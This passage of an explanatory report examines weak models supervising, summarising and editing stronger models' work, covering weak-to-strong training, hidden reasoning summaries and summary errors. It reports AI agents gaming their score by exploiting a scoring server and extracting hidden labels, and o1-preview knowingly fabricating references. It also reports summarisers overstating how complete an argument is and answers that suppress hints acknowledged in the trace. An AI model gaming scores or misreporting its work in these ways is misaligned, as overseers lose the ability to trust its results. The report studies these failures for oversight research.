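One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.78 by correcting the teacher's labels before the student learned from them. Like Weaver, it estimates how reliable a weak model is without using the correct answers.

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better. Repeat the question with different wordings and with the replies in the opposite order, and record how strongly the model leans each way and how stable its preference is.
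2. Estimate how likely the teacher's label is to be right for each pair. The estimate uses the teacher's confidence, the strong model's preference and its stability, and whether the two models agree.
3. Combine the teacher's label and the strong model's preference into a new label, using Bayes' rule.
4. Train the strong model on the new labels.
5. Use the trained model's predictions to improve the estimates from step 2, calculate the labels again and retrain. The method does this twice.

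Suppose the teacher prefers reply A, and the method estimates that labels like this one are right 60% of the time. The strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The odds in favour of A are

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.375,

which is a 27% chance, so the new label favours B. If the teacher's label were 95% reliable, the odds would be 4.75 and the new label would favour A with 83%.

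The teacher matters less here than in plain training, because the strong model's own preference can override the teacher's label. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relied on the teacher even less. Part of its training needed no labels, because it rewarded the strong model for being confident and for keeping the same preference when the two replies swapped places.

### New tasks and a production model

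The researchers tested whether two of the methods also worked for judging solutions in mathematics and code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the researchers' own result on code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the judgements the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

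In a test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data about which replies people found helpful, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The method needs the untrained model to have clear preferences, and on this data they were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues think they may have measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model to choose A or B without letting it reason first.

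The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had vanished in production. That is a fair description of this one test, but the method that scored 0.97 may still be untested on a large model. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' "most effective method", while the full report names the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. Either way, the study gives no evidence yet that a company could use these methods to train a product.

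### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their PGR without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran tests to see which programs worked. They also worked out which solutions probably came from the same model and which models tended to be right.

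Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent could train many versions of a model that differed only by chance, keep the one that scored highest and use it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted the correct labels for the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours. Testing on harder questions did not reliably expose them either, because some of the patterns in the mathematics and coding data also held there. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. The researchers were in much the same position as a weak supervisor, because they could see the agent's score but had to inspect its method to tell whether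 the score was legitimate.

### A weak model that criticises instead of labelling

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (June 2026), Jin, Li and colleagues use the weak model as a critic, which may be an easier job than labelling. The strong model writes an answer, the weak model criticises it, and the strong model revises it. The weak model does not have to know the right answer, because a general comment, such as that a condition is missing, may be enough. The researchers then train the strong model to produce the answer it would have given with the criticism, but without seeing the criticism.

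With criticism from a 3.8-billion-parameter model, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on a test of following instructions. On 121 science questions, a different pair of models improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training but ended at 39.3%. As in the OpenAI experiments, a developer would need correct answers to know when to stop training.

The method also uses correct answers during training. It keeps a criticism only if the revised answer is right, so the weak model is not really the only supervisor. A company without an answer key would need another way to remove misleading criticisms.

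It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the criticism and how much from a second attempt. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model followed the instructions at least once in 16 tries on 77.8% of tasks. With criticism and revision, this rose to 90.8%. It still rose to 88.0% when the researchers reused one criticism for every answer, choosing where possible one that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one. The content of the criticism mattered more on hard science questions. The model solved 83.8% of them at least once without criticism, 90.4% with normal criticism and 83.3% with the reused criticism.

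### Mistakes where the teacher cannot see them

A student can outperform its teacher on average and still do badly on the questions the teacher cannot judge. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this by giving students two conflicting goals. A weak teacher trained the student to prefer harmless replies, while a second source of training rewarded either harmful choices or helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

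The second goal caused the student to get some examples wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues counted how many of these new mistakes were on examples that the strong model knew and the teacher did not. They considered that a model knew an example if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right choice a probability of at least 75%. Their *deception score* is

new mistakes on examples that only the strong model knows / all new mistakes.

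If the second goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 are of this kind, the score is 0.3. In the first set of experiments, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. They rose as the student got stronger or the teacher got weaker. Putting a medium-sized model between teacher and student lowered the scores, but not to zero.

"Deception" may be too strong a word. A stronger student knows more examples that its teacher does not, so the score would rise somewhat anyway. Yang and colleagues found that it rose faster than the number of such examples, and concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive. A simpler explanation may be that the teacher's labels are uncertain or wrong on examples it does not know, so they train the student less strongly to choose the right reply, and the second goal more easily determines its choice. Training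 only on correct, confident labels did not help, which fits this explanation, because the student then learns nothing from the teacher about the examples the teacher does not know.

Either way, a supervisor with only the teacher's knowledge would find the student reliable on every answer it could judge, and would have no way to notice these mistakes.

### Small models and people as teachers

All these experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor, but a student might find a person's systematic mistakes much easier to copy than a small model's. Burns and colleagues point out that large models learn from so much human writing that future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people will say. They had no comparable training in predicting small models. If human mistakes are easier to copy, results with small teachers are too optimistic. Newer models are also trained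 on a lot of text by other models, which may make a small teacher's mistakes easier to copy as well.

People also tend to be reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones. To study this, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only, using difficulty ratings based on how human players do. The models improved on easy puzzles and often on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. Training a model on correct labels for every question people can judge may therefore not be enough to teach it to answer harder ones.

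Another concern is that the models may have seen similar questions in their original training data, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested this with student models trained on unlabelled pictures. With AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, as the teacher, two students reached PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. This suggests that weak-to-strong training does not depend on the student having seen the task before.

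A more direct test would use human teachers. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders (about eight years old) supervise the strongest models and comparing the results. The studies by Wen, Jin, Yang and their colleagues all used small models as teachers, so they cannot show whether a student model would copy more from a person.

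## Smaller models that summarise a reasoning model's thinking

Weak-to-strong training is still mostly research, but AI companies already use a second model to summarise a strong model's reasoning for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the reasoning traces of their commercial models and offer this *reasoning summary* instead.

An expert who can check the answer directly has little need for the summary. A homeowner who cannot recalculate a cable size might read the summary to find out whether the reasoning model took the loft insulation into account, but this only works if the summariser keeps that part of the reasoning.

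### From the trace to the screen

Anthropic describes the process in the most detail. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation for developers in late 2026, it works roughly like this:

1. The author model writes its trace. It restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons what does not work.
2. A different model summarises the trace, fast enough for the summary to appear bit by bit with little delay.
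3. The developer's app receives the summary, if the developer has asked for one, and then the answer.
4. If the conversation continues, the author model works from its own earlier reasoning, not from the summary.

The reasoning model never receives the summary, so a bad summary cannot make the answer worse, and its mistakes do not build up over a long conversation. But the model also cannot correct the summary, and the user has no original to compare it with. Customers pay for every token of the original reasoning, so they can tell from the bill how long it was.

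Anthropic also summarises some text that the author model writes for the user. During long jobs, several of Anthropic's models write progress updates about what they have just found and will do next. The user receives a summary of each update, normally a sentence or two, while the author model keeps the full version. For example, an update might read "the login test passes now, but I haven't tried it with expired passwords". If the summary keeps only the first half, the user won't learn that expired passwords are untested, even though the author model included this in its update.

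### From showing the trace to hiding it

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, it hid their reasoning traces and showed ChatGPT users summaries instead. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, reported that one of the company's reasons was competitive advantage, which he took to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the traces. He called the decision a big step backwards for developers, who could no longer see how a model had handled a complex prompt.

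Anthropic was more open at first, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed its raw trace except in extreme cases of harmful content. With Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, "an additional, smaller model" summarised the longer traces, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Only around 5% of traces were long enough to be summarised, and developers who needed the full traces could opt in to a Developer Mode. Willison had been frustrated to hear that Claude 4 hid some of its reasoning, but the 5% figure reassured him.

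The figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of traces, not of text. If 95 traces out of 100 are 500 tokens long and the other five are 20,000, those five contain about two-thirds of all the reasoning. They probably also come from the hardest questions, where a reader would most like to see the working.

The 5% figure no longer describes what Anthropic does. By October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* referred customers who needed full traces to the sales team. According to the current documentation, no setting returns the trace, and newer models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarising, and says it leaves out the summary by default so that the answer starts to appear sooner.

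OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements for developers. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, developers can request a summary but never the raw trace, and some have to verify their organisation first. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives "safety" as the reason. The exception is gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host these models can pass on the full trace.

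Google's *Gemini thinking* also offers summaries on request to give insight into the model's reasoning. It doesn't explain why Google withholds the trace.

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has described its summariser as smaller than the author model. OpenAI has referred to a "summarizer model" without giving its size, and Google's guide does not identify the model that writes its summaries. OpenAI and Google probably also use small summarisers because they are cheaper and faster, but this is a guess.

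### What OpenAI tested

The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), a report on the model's safety, describes tests of OpenAI's summariser. The company had trained the summariser not to produce disallowed content, such as advice on committing crimes. It gave o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, a standard set of prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, then looked for cases where the summary contained disallowed content but the answer did not. This happened in 0.06% of completions. OpenAI also checked whether summaries improperly reproduced text from the training data, and found no instances. It did not repeat the tests on o1 because both models used the same summariser.

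These tests check for material that should not be in a summary. A blank summary would pass both, so they cannot show whether a summary leaves out something the reader needs.

### Missing doubts and tidied steps

The same system card also describes doubts in the reasoning trace that a summary could leave out. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the traces and answers from about 100,000 artificial ChatGPT conversations with o1-preview and flag signs of deception. In 43 of them, the model had made something up and the trace contained evidence that it was aware of this. In most of these cases, the user asked for references to articles, books or websites and received a plausible list, while the trace showed that the model could not look them up to verify them. Such cases were rare, and GPT-4o was only 92% accurate on a small set of test cases. Still, the doubt was the most useful part of the trace in those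 conversations, and OpenAI did not report whether the summaries kept it.

The approaches a model abandons also matter to the user. Suppose the author model works out the homeowner's cable size for open air, then notices that insulation would require a thicker cable, but drops the point because the homeowner never mentioned a loft. A summary that covers only the successful calculation would be accurate, but it would leave out insulation, the one consideration the homeowner could have settled by looking in the loft.

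A summariser can also make an argument look more complete than it was. *Danus* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that work on research mathematics and write progress reports for human experts. Its developers found that a model left to itself "summarizes optimistically", such as by calling an argument "essentially complete" when one of the conditions it depended on had not been met. They responded with instructions that are mostly prohibitions. When the main agent writes summaries for another model, it must also classify every stalled line of work as either a failure of the method, in which case the statement being investigated may still be true, or evidence against the statement. A summary with only "this did not work" would leave out that distinction.

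This kind of optimism does not seem to require a weak summariser, since Danus did not involve a small model summarising a large one. A weaker model may add another problem, because it has to judge which parts of several thousand words of reasoning were important and may not be able to follow all of it. There is little public evidence on how often this happens in commercial products. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) compared displayed summaries with the underlying traces, but reported only that the traces were more detailed.

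### How a company could measure omissions

Providers have both the traces and the summaries, so they could measure omissions themselves. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) shows one way to do it. The paper is about summaries that a model uses to continue a long problem after a system has cut its earlier reasoning, but most of its measures would also suit summaries for people. Fixed rules, different for each kind of task, extract a list of items from the trace and another from the summary. The first measure is

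source-item recall = items from the trace that the summary keeps / all items in the trace.

The second measure, the *bad-item rate*, is based on summary items that are absent from the trace or conflict with a value in it. The researchers also count how often a length limit cuts the summary off, and compare how the model continues from the summary and from the full reasoning.

Suppose the trace about the cable contains ten items, including the current, the length, the voltage lost and the condition about insulation. The summary has four items. Three match the trace, so recall is 30%, and the fourth gives the wrong length. OpenAI's tests would have caught neither the low recall nor the wrong length.

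However, recall treats all items alike. A summary that kept nine of the ten items would score 90% even if it left out the insulation. A measure designed for readers would have to give more weight to doubts, assumptions and conditions, and someone who understands the subject would have to decide which ones matter. Measuring the faithfulness of document summaries involves the same difficulty, but readers of those summaries can usually open the original document.

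### The trace may not explain the answer either

Even a perfect summary would contain only what was in the trace, and the trace may not show what determined the answer. In the o1 system card, OpenAI called it an open question whether traces accurately reflect a model's thinking.

*Lie to Me* (2026) added hints to problems and checked whether models acknowledged that the hints had influenced them. It used models whose traces the researchers could read, and counted acknowledgements in the traces separately from those in the answers.

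| Model | Traces that acknowledge the hint | Answers that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three models had the most extreme differences in the study. The paper describes the result as suppression, but the models may have just given the answer without explaining how they reached it. Either way, the trace contained something important that the answer did not, and a user who sees only a summary depends on the summariser to include it.

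Traces are not always so forthcoming. The same paper cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models failed to acknowledge in their traces that a hint had influenced them. In those cases there is nothing for a summariser to pass on. The two gaps also add up. If a trace mentions a real influence 60% of the time, and the summary keeps such mentions half of the time, the reader learns of the influence in only 30% of cases. (Both figures are invented.)

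Some steps in written reasoning may not affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether each step was necessary in 16 models and found the reasoning largely "decorative" in most of them. The results varied by model and task. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics, 54% of steps were necessary. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, relied on their steps much more than general-purpose models did. But OpenAI does not release o4-mini's trace, so the test on that model presumably used steps in its visible output. Also, when two steps repeat each other, each can be unnecessary even if the model relied on one of them.

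*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further and argues that much of the reasoning takes place in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Its evidence includes experiments in which these numbers could be used to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing the relevant reasoning. This shows that the text is not the whole process, but it may still be useful, since the mathematics result for Gemini suggests that at least some steps matter.

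### Whether a summary is better than nothing

The providers have a reasonable case for summaries, since a short summary may be the only version most people would read. OpenAI's guide says a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and 20,000 tokens would take about an hour to read. Traces may also be hard to follow, since Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check.

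A separate summariser also lets the company hide harmful or offensive material from users without training the author model to write more presentable traces. OpenAI wants to monitor traces for signs of deception, which would work less well if the author model had learned to make them look good.

The objection is that readers may mistake the summary for a record of what the model did. A developer who blogs as Max argues in *The summary isn’t the thinking* that showing a summary before the answer feels like transparency without providing it. Writing the summary in the first person probably contributes to this. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question", as if the reasoning model were speaking.

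Google encourages this reading. In its guide, it advises developers who get an unexpected response to analyse the summary carefully, because they can see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion". That may help with debugging, since a developer can change the prompt and see whether the response improves. The homeowner can't test the answer this way, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

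*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined how an OpenAI model reasoned about 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers scored the final assessments but refused to score the reasoning summaries, which they called "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of the internal reasoning. The summaries were also often empty. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, apparently from the company, confirms that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes returned no summary, particularly when it had access to tools. The reply adds that GPT-5 models had an improved system for producing summaries.

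A summary is most useful when it includes something the reader can check. If it includes the assumption that no part of the cable runs through insulation, the homeowner can look in the loft. If it lists no assumptions, the homeowner cannot tell whether the author model made none or the summariser left them out.

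## Shortening and editing long documents

Unlike the user of a reasoning summary, someone reading a summary of an ordinary document can usually open the original. But people mostly ask for a summary to avoid reading the original, and many errors in a summary give them no reason to look.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose a strong model has written this paragraph in a report on car chargers. (All the figures are invented.)

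> In the maker's test, the 10 mm² cable carried 32 amps for six hours in open air at 20 °C and reached 48 °C. It may suit a loft, but only if no part of it touches insulation. It needs fixing clips every 40 cm.

A weaker model then shortens or edits the report. It can introduce at least five kinds of error:

| Error | What the weaker model does | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Writes "The cable passed its safety test" | The source mentions no pass mark |
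| Omission | Leaves out the clips | The reader doesn't learn how to fix the cable |
| Lost qualification | Writes "It suits a loft" | "May" and the condition about insulation are missing |
| Broader claim | Writes "10 mm² cable stays below 50 °C at 32 amps" | One result in open air now covers every such cable everywhere |
| Damage elsewhere | Converts the temperatures to Fahrenheit, as instructed, but also changes 40 cm to 400 cm | Nobody asked it to change the last sentence |

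Lost qualifications and broader claims overlap, since both make a statement cover more cases than the author meant. But the author stated the limit about insulation explicitly, while the limit on the test result is only implied by the description of a single test. A model can remove an implied limit like this just by changing the tense.

A homeowner who reads only the short version might wonder who ran the "safety test", but nothing in it would lead them to ask about clips or insulation.

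### What goes missing first

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that condensing a text removes exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first, and keeps the broad pattern. For example, a summary may keep the statement that a cancer drug works against several related enzymes but lose the measurements of how strongly it acts on each.

Instructions and restrictions seem to be lost just as easily. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) studied the summaries that AI agents write when they hand a job to another agent. The summaries kept the facts that the next agent needed, but tended to drop short phrases that limited how those facts could be used, such as "don't put this in the report".

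A summary can also weaken a restriction without removing it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied hand-offs in which the first agent had correctly found a requirement that someone had to meet before the work could continue. The requirement always remained in force when the next agent received it directly, but compression repeatedly turned it into a caveat that the agent could mention and then ignore. In the homeowner's case, "do not install this until an electrician has seen the loft" might become "consider asking an electrician about the loft". A measure that counts how many items a summary keeps would miss this error, because the summary still mentions the electrician.

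Omissions are common even when the weaker model has been given the reader's question. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a question and had them condense documents, such as patient records and financial reports, so that a larger model could answer it. The condensed text contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of the small models' errors, contained no answer in 33.3%, and left out details that the answer needed in 30.4%, so almost two-thirds of the errors were omissions.

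In other settings, invented claims may be the larger problem. *Faithful by Design* (2026) rated summaries of clinical trials on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. This evidence is thin because there was only one rater and 51 pairs of summaries.

### Larger and smaller summarisers

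*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), is the broadest recent comparison of model sizes. (This is not the group that had fifteen models check one another.) The researchers had 28 models, released in 2024 and 2025, summarise 1,800 conversations, from customer-service chats to meetings and screenplays. They measured completeness as the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary contained. For faithfulness, they split each summary into single facts and calculated the share that the conversation supported.

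The table shows OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which reason before they answer, and its GPT-4.1 models, which do not.

| Model | Completeness | Completeness on screenplays | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 75.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.7% | 51.8% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65.2% | 34.5% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% | 44.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.2% | 36.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.6% | 16.8% | 93.4% |

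Smaller models mostly left out more than larger ones. The gap was widest on screenplays, which averaged about 13,000 tokens, so a company that tests its summariser on short texts may overestimate it. Small reasoning models closed part of the gap and, as a group, were about as complete as large models that do not reason.

GPT-5-nano's share of unsupported facts was 6.9%, nearly twice GPT-5's 3.6%. In a summary of about 22 facts, the average in the study, GPT-5-nano would include about 1.5 unsupported facts and GPT-5 about 0.8. Reasoning did not improve faithfulness and sometimes reduced it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was much more complete than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 (71.7% against 60.1%) but slightly less faithful (95.7% against 96.2%).

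A model also marked the summaries. It had a balanced accuracy of 87%, measured against human markers' decisions, at judging whether the conversation supported a fact, so faithfulness gaps of a point or less between models don't mean much. The gaps in completeness are much larger, and two other models that marked a sample of the summaries ranked the summarisers almost identically.

Very small models can be far less faithful than larger ones. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), between 64% and 83% of summaries by Llama 3.2 1B were unfaithful, depending on the type of text, compared with 17% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are percentages of whole summaries, so they look worse than percentages of single facts would.

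Some studies found that larger models did no better than smaller ones, or even did worse. In *SAUCE* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 covered less of the source than R1 did but was more faithful to it. One proposed reason is that the smaller model is less able to interpret the text and so quotes it more. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that larger models did not necessarily write better one-line summaries of scientific papers. In *When Less is More* (2026), compressors with 8 or 32 billion parameters preserved specific facts less reliably than much smaller ones, but they compressed text for another model to reconstruct, which is quite different from summarising it for a person. If quoting explains the result in *SAUCE*, a company with a small summariser might do better to have it select sentences than rephrase them.

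A strong question-answering model does not make up for a weak summariser, because it cannot use information that the summariser has dropped. When He and colleagues replaced a summariser of about 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion, accuracy on questions about patient records rose by 60%. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model that answered the questions with one of 405 billion raised accuracy by no more than 12%.

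### Claims that grow in the summary

A good deal of research on broader claims concerns science, where it matters whether a treatment worked for the patients in a trial or works for everybody. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

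- from a specific group to a whole category ("75% of the participants improved" becomes "patients improve")
- from the past to the present tense ("the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain")
- from a finding to a recommendation ("patients benefited" becomes "doctors should prescribe it").

One of the original abstracts reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, many of them on other treatment, and had no effect on body-mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". It omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

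The table gives the share of texts with at least one such general conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and four models' summaries of them.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a general conclusion, and nobody knows why. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and did slightly better with the instruction. A lower *temperature* setting, which makes a model's choice of words less random, was associated with far fewer general conclusions.

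The researchers also compared AI and expert summaries of 100 medical articles. The AI summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the experts had written theirs for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts did better, as the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a general conclusion.

Peters and Chin-Yee applied a strict standard. One of their examples is a change from "bariatric surgery was associated with" fewer cancers to "is associated with", though many readers would take the two to mean the same thing. They did not assess whether the broader claims were true. The figures measure how often the models changed the scope of a conclusion, and harmful changes were probably less common.

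Overgeneralising does not seem to be particular to weak models. Most of the newer models in the study did it more than the older ones, and summaries by the Claude models, old and new, did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. All ten models are now well out of date, so a company would have to test its own summariser.

### What a second pass changes

Having a model revise its summary against the source helps a little. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested this in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) with five of the strongest models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model checked its own draft against the source for mistakes, omissions and unjustified statements, then wrote a new version. People then compared the results with human summaries of the same 120 documents.

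The table gives the share of comparisons that the *human* summary won, averaged over the five models, so a lower number is better for the models.

| Quality | First draft | After revision | Change for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 71% | 69% | Slightly better |
| Faithfulness | 68% | 64% | Better |
| Coherence | 42% | 44% | Slightly worse |
| Conciseness | 49% | 56% | Worse |

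The direction of these figures is easy to misread. The paper suggests that revision sometimes reduced coverage because the models dropped uncertain content, but informativeness improved slightly in its results. With only 120 documents, changes of 2 to 4 points could also be due to chance.

Each model revised its own work, so the test does not show what a weaker model would do with a stronger one's work. Even after revision, people preferred the human summaries for faithfulness in almost two-thirds of comparisons, although the models' summaries were still more coherent. A non-expert reading a summary can judge only its coherence.

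### Rewriting the same text many times

A document may go through several models, or through one model several times. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version of this with small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, a model translated an English text into another language and back 100 times.

In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was about a bus that had been fined $50,000. After a hundred, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation, and it included an explosion. Small errors can add up to changes this large because each round treats the previous version as correct.

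Texts stayed much more accurate when translated through French than through Thai. The researchers also had models rephrase 30 English articles repeatedly, and the facts gradually changed even though the models were told to preserve the full meaning. Stricter instructions and a lower temperature slowed the loss of accuracy in translation. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped a little in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same.

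A series of different edits by current models is a more realistic test than translating a text 100 times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and subtitles. They gave instructions in pairs, where the second instruction reversed the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back in order of date. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage without writing reference answers. Each test had ten such pairs, or 20 edits.

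| Model | Similarity to the original after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3% | 10.0% |

Most of the damage came from a few bad edits that each lowered the score by 10 points or more, rather than from the gradual decline the averages suggest. About 55% of GPT-5.4's runs included at least one of these edits. A user who delegates editing is therefore likely to get some good results before a serious failure, and may stop checking.

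Weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into the content they kept. A missing section may be easier to spot than a changed number, so a stronger model's errors could be fewer but harder to find.

These edits were demanding because most required the model to reorganise a whole document. Changes to small passages caused less damage, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code almost perfectly. A request to fix three sentences in the homeowner's report would probably go much better than the table suggests. File-editing tools did not help the models, at least in the study's simple set-up.

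### When the source is a stronger model's work

Nearly all of this research used text written by people. A strong model's writing might be easier for a weaker model to condense, because it tends to be orderly, or harder, because it may contain reasoning the weaker model cannot follow.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, come closest to testing this. They gave AI agents jobs such as reproducing the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch. The jobs were long enough to need compaction, in which a summary replaces the record of the work so far. Usually the agent wrote the summary itself, but in one condition the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it.

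When agents were asked to reproduce papers, using a smaller summariser lowered some agents' scores by up to 20 percentage points and made no difference to others. A company therefore cannot assume that a smaller summariser that works with one author model will work with another. The evidence is weak because the test covered only three papers, with two runs on each. No method of shortening the record made a significant difference on a second task, rebuilding a program.

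Scores can also stay high when summaries drop rules. The program-building task had three rules against cheating, including one against using the internet. On average, the first summary was missing about one of the three, and the tenth was missing about two. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

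Salle and colleagues suggest that the agents did so well because they could reread their own files. The goal and the work so far were on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A person who receives only the shortened text is worse off than the agents because they can't see anything it leaves out.

### When replacing answers lowers accuracy

An editor that replaces what it considers wrong can make a good author model's work worse. The author model from the start of the report gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The editor accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 17% of the wrong ones, so it replaces 45 right answers and 17 wrong ones.

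After editing, 855 of the author model's 900 right answers remain. To get back to 900, the editor needs 45 of its 62 replacements to be right, or 73%. If it instead rejects 68% of the wrong answers, it makes 113 replacements and still needs 45 to be right, or 40%.

For the general rule, *a*, TPR and TNR have the same meaning as in the first worked example, and *r* is the share of the editor's replacements that are right. Then

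accuracy after editing = *a* × TPR + *r* × [*a*(1 − TPR) + (1 − *a*) × TNR].

This is higher than *a* only if

*r* > *a*(1 − TPR) / [*a*(1 − TPR) + (1 − *a*) × TNR].

The right-hand side is the share of replaced answers that were originally right, so the editor has to be right more often than the author model on the answers it replaces.

| Share of replacements that are right | Final accuracy, editor rejects 17% of wrong answers | Final accuracy, editor rejects 68% of wrong answers |
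|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.6% | 91.2% |
| 75% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 95.7% |

The threshold rises as the author model improves. If the author model is right 99% of the time and the editor's two rates stay the same, the editor must be right on 97% of its replacements in the first case and 88% in the second.

On questions with only one right answer, the first editor cannot raise accuracy. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, so the editor can improve at most the 17 wrong answers, and accuracy falls to 87.2% at best. The second editor can raise accuracy only if it fixes more than 45 of its 68 wrong answers, or about two-thirds. An editor does better if it works out its own answer and leaves the text alone when that answer matches the author model's. It also does better on questions with several good answers, because it can replace one right answer with another.

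### Flagging a passage instead

The editor could instead flag suspected errors without changing the text, so it cannot introduce new ones. At the same rates, 27% of the first editor's flags would be justified, compared with 60% of the second's.

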